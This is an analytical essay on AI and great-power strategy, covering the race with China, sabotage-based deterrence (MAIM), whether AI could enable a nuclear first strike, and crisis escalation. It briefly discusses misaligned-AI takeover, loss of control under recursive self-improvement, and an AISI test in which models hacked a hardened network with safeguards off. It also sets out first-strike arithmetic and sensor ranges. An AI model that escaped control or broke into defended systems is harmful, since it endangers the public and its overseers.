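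In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore proposes giving more power to assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. These usually have at most a few hundred members, because a real discussion among millions is impossible. She has since suggested that AI might allow more people to take part by moderating many small discussions at once, translating between languages and summarising what people said. If this works, AI would strengthen the input stage of the democratic loop as well as straining it. But governments may not use it this way, since those in office may not want to share power.

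### Whether there is time to respond

All of these arguments assume that there will be time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one state an advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the advantage develops faster, even temporarily, the rivals face a window of vulnerability.

AI development sped up in 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help in writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

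Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that their argument is about diffusion, so it holds however fast invention becomes. There was some economic evidence for this view. In the spring of 2026, Thompson observed that American growth was still average, unemployment was still below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Slow diffusion offers much less protection against attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An intelligence agency may be in a similar position. Winter-Levy notes that rivals would see new sensors or missile defences being built, but might not notice if the agency used better AI to analyse satellite images it already collected. He thinks testing, military bureaucracy and leaders' fear of a mistake would still cause delays, but he does not know how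 long these would last. Pimpale (2026) is less reassured, and warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could upset mutual deterrence.

Critics also doubt that diffusion will stay slow. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that diffusion will be slow and that progress has strict speed limits. Factories needed decades to reorganise around electricity partly because people had to work out how to do it. AI that learned and adapted as well as the best human experts could do much of that work itself.

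Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, they agreed that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone developed and deployed such a system within a decade. They considered this unlikely because they believed such AI would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast had already proved wrong in mathematics and theoretical computer science by autumn 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, though he added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

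A sudden lead would be harder to adapt to if it were secret, because states and regulators cannot prepare countermeasures against something they have not noticed. Both groups in the Asterisk essay agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. Lalwani also thinks governments should take a sudden takeoff seriously, even if it is improbable. She recommends checking nuclear systems now for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, keeping communication open between rivals, and being careful with public talk of a race to build a decisive weapon.

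## The case for staying ahead instead of coordinating

If rivals would struggle to adapt to a sudden lead in AI, a government may decide it is safest to hold the lead itself. Advocates of the American hydrogen bomb reasoned this way about Russia, and the Trump administration reasons this way about China. Some strategists share the administration's distrust of promises but think an open race for dominance would be too dangerous. They want states to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to dominance, so that no state wins the race.

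### The argument from national lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. A country that had AGI while its competitors did not could automate most work, speed up its research and turn the results into weapons. It might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Unlike the loser of an ordinary economic contest, a country that lost this race might never be able to catch up.

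An agreement to hold back offers little protection if one side can break it in secret. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the Cold War balance between the superpowers, but one hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants development to slow down. Yet according to *Donald Trump respinge apelurile pentru încetinirea dezvoltării AI* (Sfrijan, 2026), even he thinks a deal between the United States and China would need strict verification, which could take years to build. Until that verification exists, the side that kept its word would run the greater risk.

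A leader also has more time for safety testing. A country 12 months ahead can spend six months testing a model and still be in front, while a country level with its rival falls behind as soon as it pauses. The leader has the most capable systems to study, which matters because safety methods that work on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. It can also look for holes in its own defences before anyone else has the tools to exploit them. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos exposed major software vulnerabilities, and the US Treasury worked with the country's 11 largest banks to get them patched.

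Many supporters add that if any country is going to dominate, it should be a democracy. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI first. An authoritarian winner might abolish free elections and make its control of the population permanent. This is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner, but it depends on a democratic government with unmatched power remaining accountable to its voters, and few advocates of racing explain what would ensure that.

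### The Trump administration's position in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together and on democratic governments to negotiate with China. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

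President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails but said that critics were raising dangers that won't happen, and that winning would help address the risks. On 26 September, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more and added that a leader doesn't "open it up".

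Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages talks with China on AI, has given the fullest version of the argument. He said in September that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget (The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). In May he told CNBC that China was willing to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would write American values into its rules and "roll those out to the world". In November he said that Chinese models had spread around the world and that every AI-based attack came from them, so the best protection was to keep American laboratories at the frontier (Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*).

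In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still supports some cooperation, namely sharing testing methods and having a channel for reporting serious incidents, both of which came out of the year's summits. But his claim about attacks is too sweeping. In May, American officials worried that criminals and terrorists would exploit Mythos, an American model. A lead helps defenders only if they fix their systems before attackers get similar tools, whichever country those tools come from.

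A larger gap in the administration's case is that a lead gives the United States time to be cautious only if it is willing to use some of that lead, and Trump has said he will not slow down. His former AI adviser David Sacks replied to Amodei that a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anyone's permission. But if Anthropic paused for six months, it could fall behind OpenAI and Google, even though the United States might still be ahead of China. American companies would need common rules to turn the national lead into time for testing. Sacks and Bessent distrust such rules because they suspect that large laboratories would use them to shut out newer competitors.

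### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose another way to prevent a rival's victory. They argue that a state should fear a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or would endanger everyone by losing control of it. States would therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and each state, expecting this, would have a reason not to attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

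The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, whereas MAIM requires each side's AI projects to stay exposed to one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the narrow margin this leaves for security, which has to be good enough to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival states to watch the work and disrupt it. A government that wanted to protect a national lead would want security to be as tight as possible.

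**Visible projects.** Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress may depend on algorithms, which are harder to observe. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Washington might mistake a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack it, or it might miss a real breakthrough. The spying that MAIM requires would also help each side steal the other's methods.

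**Known red lines.** Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the main line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They don't think a line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the threshold lies. But a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas the change from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them would happen gradually inside a company. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps and no obvious moment to attack. One critic also thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

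**Controlled escalation.** Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss these steps in advance, so that each can recognise a warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will make AI projects much harder to hack, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. Mazarr, of RAND, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He expects each side to watch the other, ready to strike at short notice. This resembles Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, with data centres in place of vulnerable missiles.

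Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They also argue that the danger of attack comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair reply to critics who blame the proposal for every risk of escalation, but it does not show that leaders who had publicly threatened sabotage would be less likely to act on a false alarm.

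It is also unclear how far MAIM differs from coordination. Its more stable forms include inspections and enforcement, and Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to bring reluctant states to an agreement. Yet *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece in favour of MAIM, lists maintaining "strategic advantage" among MAIM's purposes. China would have little reason to accept rules that it expected to preserve an American lead.

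RAND researchers have suggested ways to avoid both racing and threats. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up its own investment and makes its infrastructure harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting the pace of AI. Such plans depend less on trust, but they work only if no single advance is decisive, and advocates of racing and of MAIM both fear that one could be.

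### Would coordination concentrate power?

Some people oppose strong global coordination even if it could work. To stop everyone from building a dangerous system, an authority would need to inspect data centres anywhere and punish violators. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour cooperation, accept that enforcement would have to be very strong and might need to respond to quite small violations. Whoever controlled such an authority could favour some companies, block others and decide what research was legal. If the authority became corrupt or oppressive, there might be no outside power able to resist it.

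The danger of concentrating power is a serious objection to a single world regulator. It has less force against a treaty between states that monitor each other, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited both superpowers without putting anyone above them. People who want their own country to win the race cannot easily raise this objection, because a decisive national advantage would concentrate power at least as much. Racing may weaken democratic control even before anyone wins, because it gives governments and companies reason to keep their research secret, and citizens cannot judge a programme they know nothing about.

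### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing is against a country's own interests, even if the country is likely to win. Their first reason is that a race raises several risks at once: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war by the side that is losing, and a slow transfer of power to machines. Better alignment would directly address only the first. Reducing the others requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create however quickly AI improves.

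Racing also leaves less time for alignment research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Testing loses much of its value too if competition prevents developers from stopping when they find that a model is unsafe.

The benefit of winning may also be smaller than it looks. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but give no decisive advantage over one that was slightly behind. The winner would need a large lead, and rivals have several ways to keep it small. They can steal models, since AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five recognised security levels and could not keep out a determined state. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, American security agencies said that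 Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. Bessent told Congress that distillation was a polite word for stealing (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). If distillation is happening on the scale he says, his case that the United States can rely on its lead is weaker.

Rapid self-improvement by AI might open a gap too quickly for rivals to close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the AI harder to control, and that a government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This makes a lasting lead less likely, though they acknowledge that it does not rule one out.

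They summarise the dispute with illustrative payoffs, of which only the order matters:

| Outcome for one country | Advocates of racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two versions, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would do better if neither raced. In the last version, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But under their numbers, racing is still better if there is any chance that the rival will race and a country's own choice does not affect that chance, because against a rival that races, a country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If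 cooperation brought extra benefits, such as shared safety research, joint restraint could become the best outcome for both, but each would still need confidence that the other would hold back.

Their case therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They give plausible reasons to think it does. A country that races convinces its rival to race too, and a country that holds back can still use deterrence or offer a deal. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, and they treat the likelihood of sufficient cooperation as outside their paper's scope. Bessent worries most about these cases.

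Bessent treats China's behaviour as fixed. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support in China's public rhetoric or investment for the view that it was racing to AGI. That may have changed since, and Victor Gao of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, has said that China will never let any country achieve AI dominance. But a country might say this either because it had always meant to race or because it feared an American victory. China's response to an American offer to slow down in return for inspections would be better evidence of its intentions, but in September Trump ruled out slowing down.

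## Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike?

The value of a lead in AI depends largely on whether the leading country could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. If it could not, disputes between them would still depend on each side's willingness to risk nuclear war. No country has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack, so the evidence comes from physics, Cold War history and tests of AI in other settings.

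### What an attacker would have to do

To escape devastating retaliation, an attacker would have to do six things almost simultaneously:

- find and destroy the submarines at sea,
- find and destroy the missiles on mobile launchers,
- destroy the missiles in hardened silos,
- strike before the defender can launch on warning,
- disable or delay the NC3 systems that carry the order to retaliate, and
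- intercept the missiles that survive.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a country with a large AI lead could carry out a disarming first strike by the mid-2030s. He argues that such a strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost by doing most of the engineering. He also notes a political obstacle, the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

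Success at one task can partly make up for failure at another. For example, good missile defences could intercept the missiles from a few launchers that the attacker missed. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons, bombers are on their airfields and most submarines are in port. The attacker would only have to search for the few submarines on patrol. But preparing the attack would take months and involve many branches of the attacker's armed forces. If the defender noticed, it could send out its submarines and launchers, and the attacker would then have to find them all.

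### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99% raises the chance of destroying all ten to about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one survivor could devastate the attacker.

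The calculation assumes that each failure has its own cause, such as a faulty torpedo or a noisy patch of sea. That assumption would be wrong if the attack depended on a single breakthrough in detection. For example, a new sensor might have a 95% chance of revealing every submarine and a 5% chance of revealing none. Each submarine would still have a 95% chance of being found and destroyed, but the chance of destroying all ten would rise from 60% to 95%.

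The new sensor also makes complete failure more likely. If the attempts were independent, three or more submarines would survive only about 1% of the time. With the sensor, all ten would survive 5% of the time. A decoy that fooled the sensor once could fool it everywhere.

The attacker also could not measure that 95%, because it could not rehearse the strike. The figure would only be a statement of the attacker's confidence in an untested system. Winter-Levy's co-author Lalwani doubted that a president would unquestioningly accept an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

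### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic radiation, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for machinery and propellers without revealing the searcher, but modern submarines are hard to hear because they are very quiet and the sea is noisy. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, a channel about 250 km wide that leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. The study estimated that a listening array towed by an American ship could detect a slow submarine from 1 to 6 km away, and a large array on the seabed from 5 to 63 km.

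Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at 50 to 100 km, though exact figures are secret. But a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the searcher can detect it, which gives it time to leave.

Other methods look for the disturbance a submarine causes:

- **Radar.** Satellites can sometimes pick up the faint wake that a submarine leaves on the surface. The wake weakens when the submarine goes deeper or slower, and Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar can reliably track missile submarines in the open ocean.
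- **Laser light.** Pimpale suggests adding satellites that measure depth with laser pulses, which could detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather.
- **Magnetism.** A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft or drones can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so at six kilometres it is 216 times weaker. Some researchers claim that range for new quantum sensors, but American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in.

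AI could combine weak signals from all these sensors, filter out noise and steer underwater drones. But a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine, and making the software sensitive enough to miss fewer submarines also produces more false alarms. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. AI also cannot recover information that the sensors never collected.

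Movement makes the search harder still. A ship looking for a stationary object can sweep an area once and be sure of passing over it, but a moving submarine may slip into water that the ship has already searched. In the simplest model, the chance of finding it by time *t* is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. After one sweep the chance is 63%. Reaching 95% takes three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99% more than four times as long. This model leaves out false alarms and assumes that the submarine isn't trying to evade the searcher.

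Defenders can make each of these problems worse. They can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, jam listening arrays with noise, or cut the links that carry data from the sensors. A Russian design bureau has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 km.

Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in "bastions", areas close to home that their navies can protect. An American attack submarine searching a bastion risks being detected itself, and the risk grows the longer it searches. If the defender's sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender will make the first detection 75% of the time. The defender can improve those odds by laying more sensors.

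Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and also thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals improved detection, and it did so gradually.

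A state's missile submarines can become trackable for a time, and the state may not know it. In the mid-1980s the commander of the American Pacific Fleet believed he knew where every Soviet missile submarine was. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and for years they had to pass through a narrow stretch of the Atlantic where the United States had laid listening devices. American intelligence also tapped Soviet undersea cables. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were again making submarines easier to find, though Pimpale observes that they did not examine these technologies in depth.

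Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about ordinary technical progress. But Stefanick assumes that Russia, China and the United States will improve their technology roughly in parallel, whereas Pimpale imagines one country gaining many years on the others. He thinks that, with enough help from AI, that country could field a network of sensors in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven to build a new kind of submarine. However, the rival could deploy countermeasures such as decoys, jammers and seabed sensors much sooner, because they do not require a new submarine. The physical evidence therefore favours the submarines, unless one country gains a far larger lead than any has now.

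### Finding mobile launchers

AI is a greater threat to missiles on trucks than to those on submarines, because radar and cameras work much better on land than at sea. Winter-Levy describes finding the trucks as a classic problem of recognising patterns in a large body of data. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. It could also train image recognition software on its many pictures of Chinese launchers, which China has paraded through Beijing.

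In most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so the software would not have to find its exact position. Ten minutes after its last satellite image, a launcher that can drive at 60 km an hour could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is nine times as large. More frequent images and faster analysis would shrink the area and reduce the number of warheads needed.

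The same geometry helps the defender, since a launcher that drives twice as fast can reach an area four times as large. Crews can also move at night or under cloud (although radar works in both), hide in tunnels or under bridges, and deploy dummy launchers. In a crisis, their government might attack the satellites themselves. Most of these measures are cheap, but they depend on the launchers having left their garrisons, and a surprise attack in peacetime might hit them before they leave.

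### Destroying silos with smaller weapons

Missile silos don't move, and every nuclear power can find its rivals' silos on satellite images. Concrete and steel protect them, so an attacker needs almost a direct hit. If a warhead can destroy a silo from 100 metres away, and half of all warheads land within 100 metres of their target, one warhead has an even chance of destroying the silo. Halving the typical miss distance raises that chance to about 94% in the standard model of missile accuracy.

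Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, so a warhead that lands half as far from the silo can do the same damage with an eighth of the power.

Lieber and Press used this relationship in 2017 to argue that improvements in accuracy had made nuclear forces more vulnerable. Cold War planners needed bombs of hundreds of kilotons, which would have thrown up enough radioactive dust to kill millions of people. Very accurate, low-yield weapons could produce little or no fallout. On Pimpale's account of their work, a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands rather than millions, and leaders might be more willing to consider one.

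That estimate counts only the deaths from a strike that succeeds. If a few large missiles survived and hit the attacker's cities, far more people would die. A successful strike would also take an enormous number of weapons. In a 2006 study, Lieber and Press modelled an American attack on Russia with 2,890 warheads aimed at 799 points. Pimpale says that study made several optimistic assumptions, and Russia's early warning system has improved since then.

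### Beating launch on warning

Even an accurate warhead cannot destroy a missile that has already left its silo. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, work out who is responsible, authorise a response and send the order. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the situation and decide.

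An attacker could give the target country's leaders less time to respond by launching from submarines near the coast. Missiles on a low, flat path could reach targets deep inland in about ten minutes and coastal ones in under five. Killing the leaders would cause further delay, perhaps another ten minutes on Pimpale's rough estimate, but might leave nobody with the authority to surrender.

AI adds little here, since these submarines and missiles already exist. Pimpale himself considers this the part of a first strike that depends least on AI. An attacker's main difficulty would be not knowing how the defender would respond. American officials have said in the past that the United States would wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, but a directive President Reagan signed in 1981 aimed to keep Soviet planners uncertain whether it would. Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear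 weapons if it had reliable information that a massive attack was crossing its border. Chinese military writing also allows for a launch before enemy warheads land.

### Cyberattack on command systems

The American NC3 network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, and command posts in aircraft and bunkers. Bombing all of them would be very hard, partly because some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3. Even a temporary disruption could give an attacker time to destroy more of the missiles.

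AI models became much better at hacking during 2026. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11.

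Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

In some respects the test network resembled a military network more than an ordinary company's. Zero Energy used no cloud services, and the models worked without internet access. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

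NC3 networks are probably among the best defended in the world, and a state attacking them would face four further problems.

1. **Variety.** States use several networks with different software and radio frequencies, and some parts may not be digital at all. A method that worked on one might fail on the next.
2. **Timing.** Fifteen hours is fast for a break-in but very slow beside a 30-minute missile flight. The attacker would have to get in beforehand and stay hidden.
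3. **Discovery.** If the defender found the intruder, it might think that a nuclear attack was about to begin.
4. **Testing.** In Zero Energy the goal was to recover an administrator's password data, so success was easy to confirm. An attacker on NC3 could rehearse only on a replica, built from incomplete intelligence, and would learn whether the plan worked after it had launched its missiles.

The AISI result is therefore strong evidence that AI can find previously unknown routes through a hardened network, but only weak evidence that it could disable an actively defended NC3 system at a chosen moment. The result still makes Lalwani's proposal to search nuclear systems for weaknesses more urgent, and defenders could use similar models for that search.

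### Missile defence and the cost of stopping one more missile

After a first strike, missile defences would have to stop any warheads the other side could still launch. An interceptor has to hit a warhead moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys that look the same to radar and heat sensors. Pimpale says the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, and each interceptor's chance of a hit was independent of the others, it would stop each warhead about 96% of the time. But it could engage only 11 warheads this way, many fewer than one surviving submarine could launch, and it would stop all 11 only about 63% of the time.

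Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio to explain why countries have not built more interceptors. The ratio compares the cost of stopping one additional weapon with the cost of that weapon. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so a country that builds defences will run out of money before its attacker does. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper than attack.

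| Cost of a missile | Cost of an interceptor | Spending needed to offset $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |

If interceptors were cheap, a country could station tens of thousands of them in space. The United States considered this in the 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles and gave it up because of the cost. Pimpale says the country is pursuing the idea again through Golden Dome, its current missile defence programme.

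The reasoning about the ratio is sound, but Pimpale's example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. He predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would only bring the two sides level, as in the middle row of the table.

Pimpale's evidence from industry suggests that a hundredfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, he found that research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration, legal work and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies would still have between 31% and 51% of their present costs. Pimpale expects AI to reduce these remaining costs too. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only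 a few thousand. But a hundredfold reduction would also require eliminating nearly all the cost of materials, assembly and testing.

Decoys could almost eliminate the defence's cost advantage, even if its interceptors always hit. Suppose each missile carried nine decoys, at an illustrative $10,000 each, and the defence could not tell them from the real warhead. The missile and its decoys would cost $1.09 million, while the ten interceptors needed to stop them would cost $1 million, at $100,000 each. Winter-Levy says building more decoys is often much cheaper than building more interceptors. AI might learn to spot decoys, but rivals could feed it misleading data by altering their missile tests.

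A successful first strike would shift the cost ratio between interceptors and missiles in the attacker's favour. If the strike destroyed nine missiles out of ten, the country attacked would have to buy ten missiles, for $10 million, to have one left to fire. A $10 million interceptor would then cost the attacker as much as each surviving missile cost the other side, leaving aside the cost of the strike. Missile defence is therefore more worrying when combined with better detection. It also creates a security dilemma, because rivals have reason to treat new interceptors as offensive.

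Pimpale's example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. Unless the lead grew a great deal, the rival would have similar AI long before then and could use it to build cheaper missiles and decoys.

A rival would probably also learn of a missile defence project before it was finished. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still could not stop a Russian attack. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences altogether.

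### How belief in vulnerability changes policy

These obstacles make a successful disarming strike unlikely in the near future, but governments may act on the fear of one much sooner. By Schelling's reasoning, leaders who overestimate the advantage of striking first will act as if it were real. A country that thinks its rival might soon be able to destroy its submarines can therefore react to that threat even if the rival doesn't have the capability.

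Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions, rely more on launch on warning and threaten one another's satellites and AI industries. Some of this is already happening for reasons that have little to do with AI. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. Fear of an American first strike reportedly helped persuade China to prepare for launch on warning, although its leaders may have had other motives too.

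Such precautions protect a country's weapons but make accidents more likely. One night in 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that hundreds of missiles were flying towards the United States. He learned it was a false alarm a minute before he planned to call the president. Governments that expect ten minutes' warning instead of 30 have less time to discover such a mistake. Winter-Levy adds that launchers which drive faster to avoid detection are more likely to crash, and that crews who stay off the radio to avoid interception are harder to control.

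Governments may also find it hard to reassure each other. The United States could let China count its interceptors and satellites, but it could not easily prove that it has no software that can find Chinese launchers in the images it already collects.

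## Does AI make leaders more likely to escalate a crisis?

Even if no country can disarm a nuclear rival, leaders in a crisis still have to judge what the other side is doing and decide how to respond. AI could make them more likely to escalate in three ways. Models that advise officials may tend to recommend escalation. Automated warning systems may report an attack that is not happening, or people may trust their alarms too much. AI-guided weapons may leave leaders less time to think. A person still makes the final decision in all three cases. They attract less attention than the possibility of a machine launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, but they are more likely.

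### AI in nuclear command today

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of American nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. AI could assist with any of them, but an error in a maintenance schedule would matter much less than an error in reading a radar signal or drafting options for a president.

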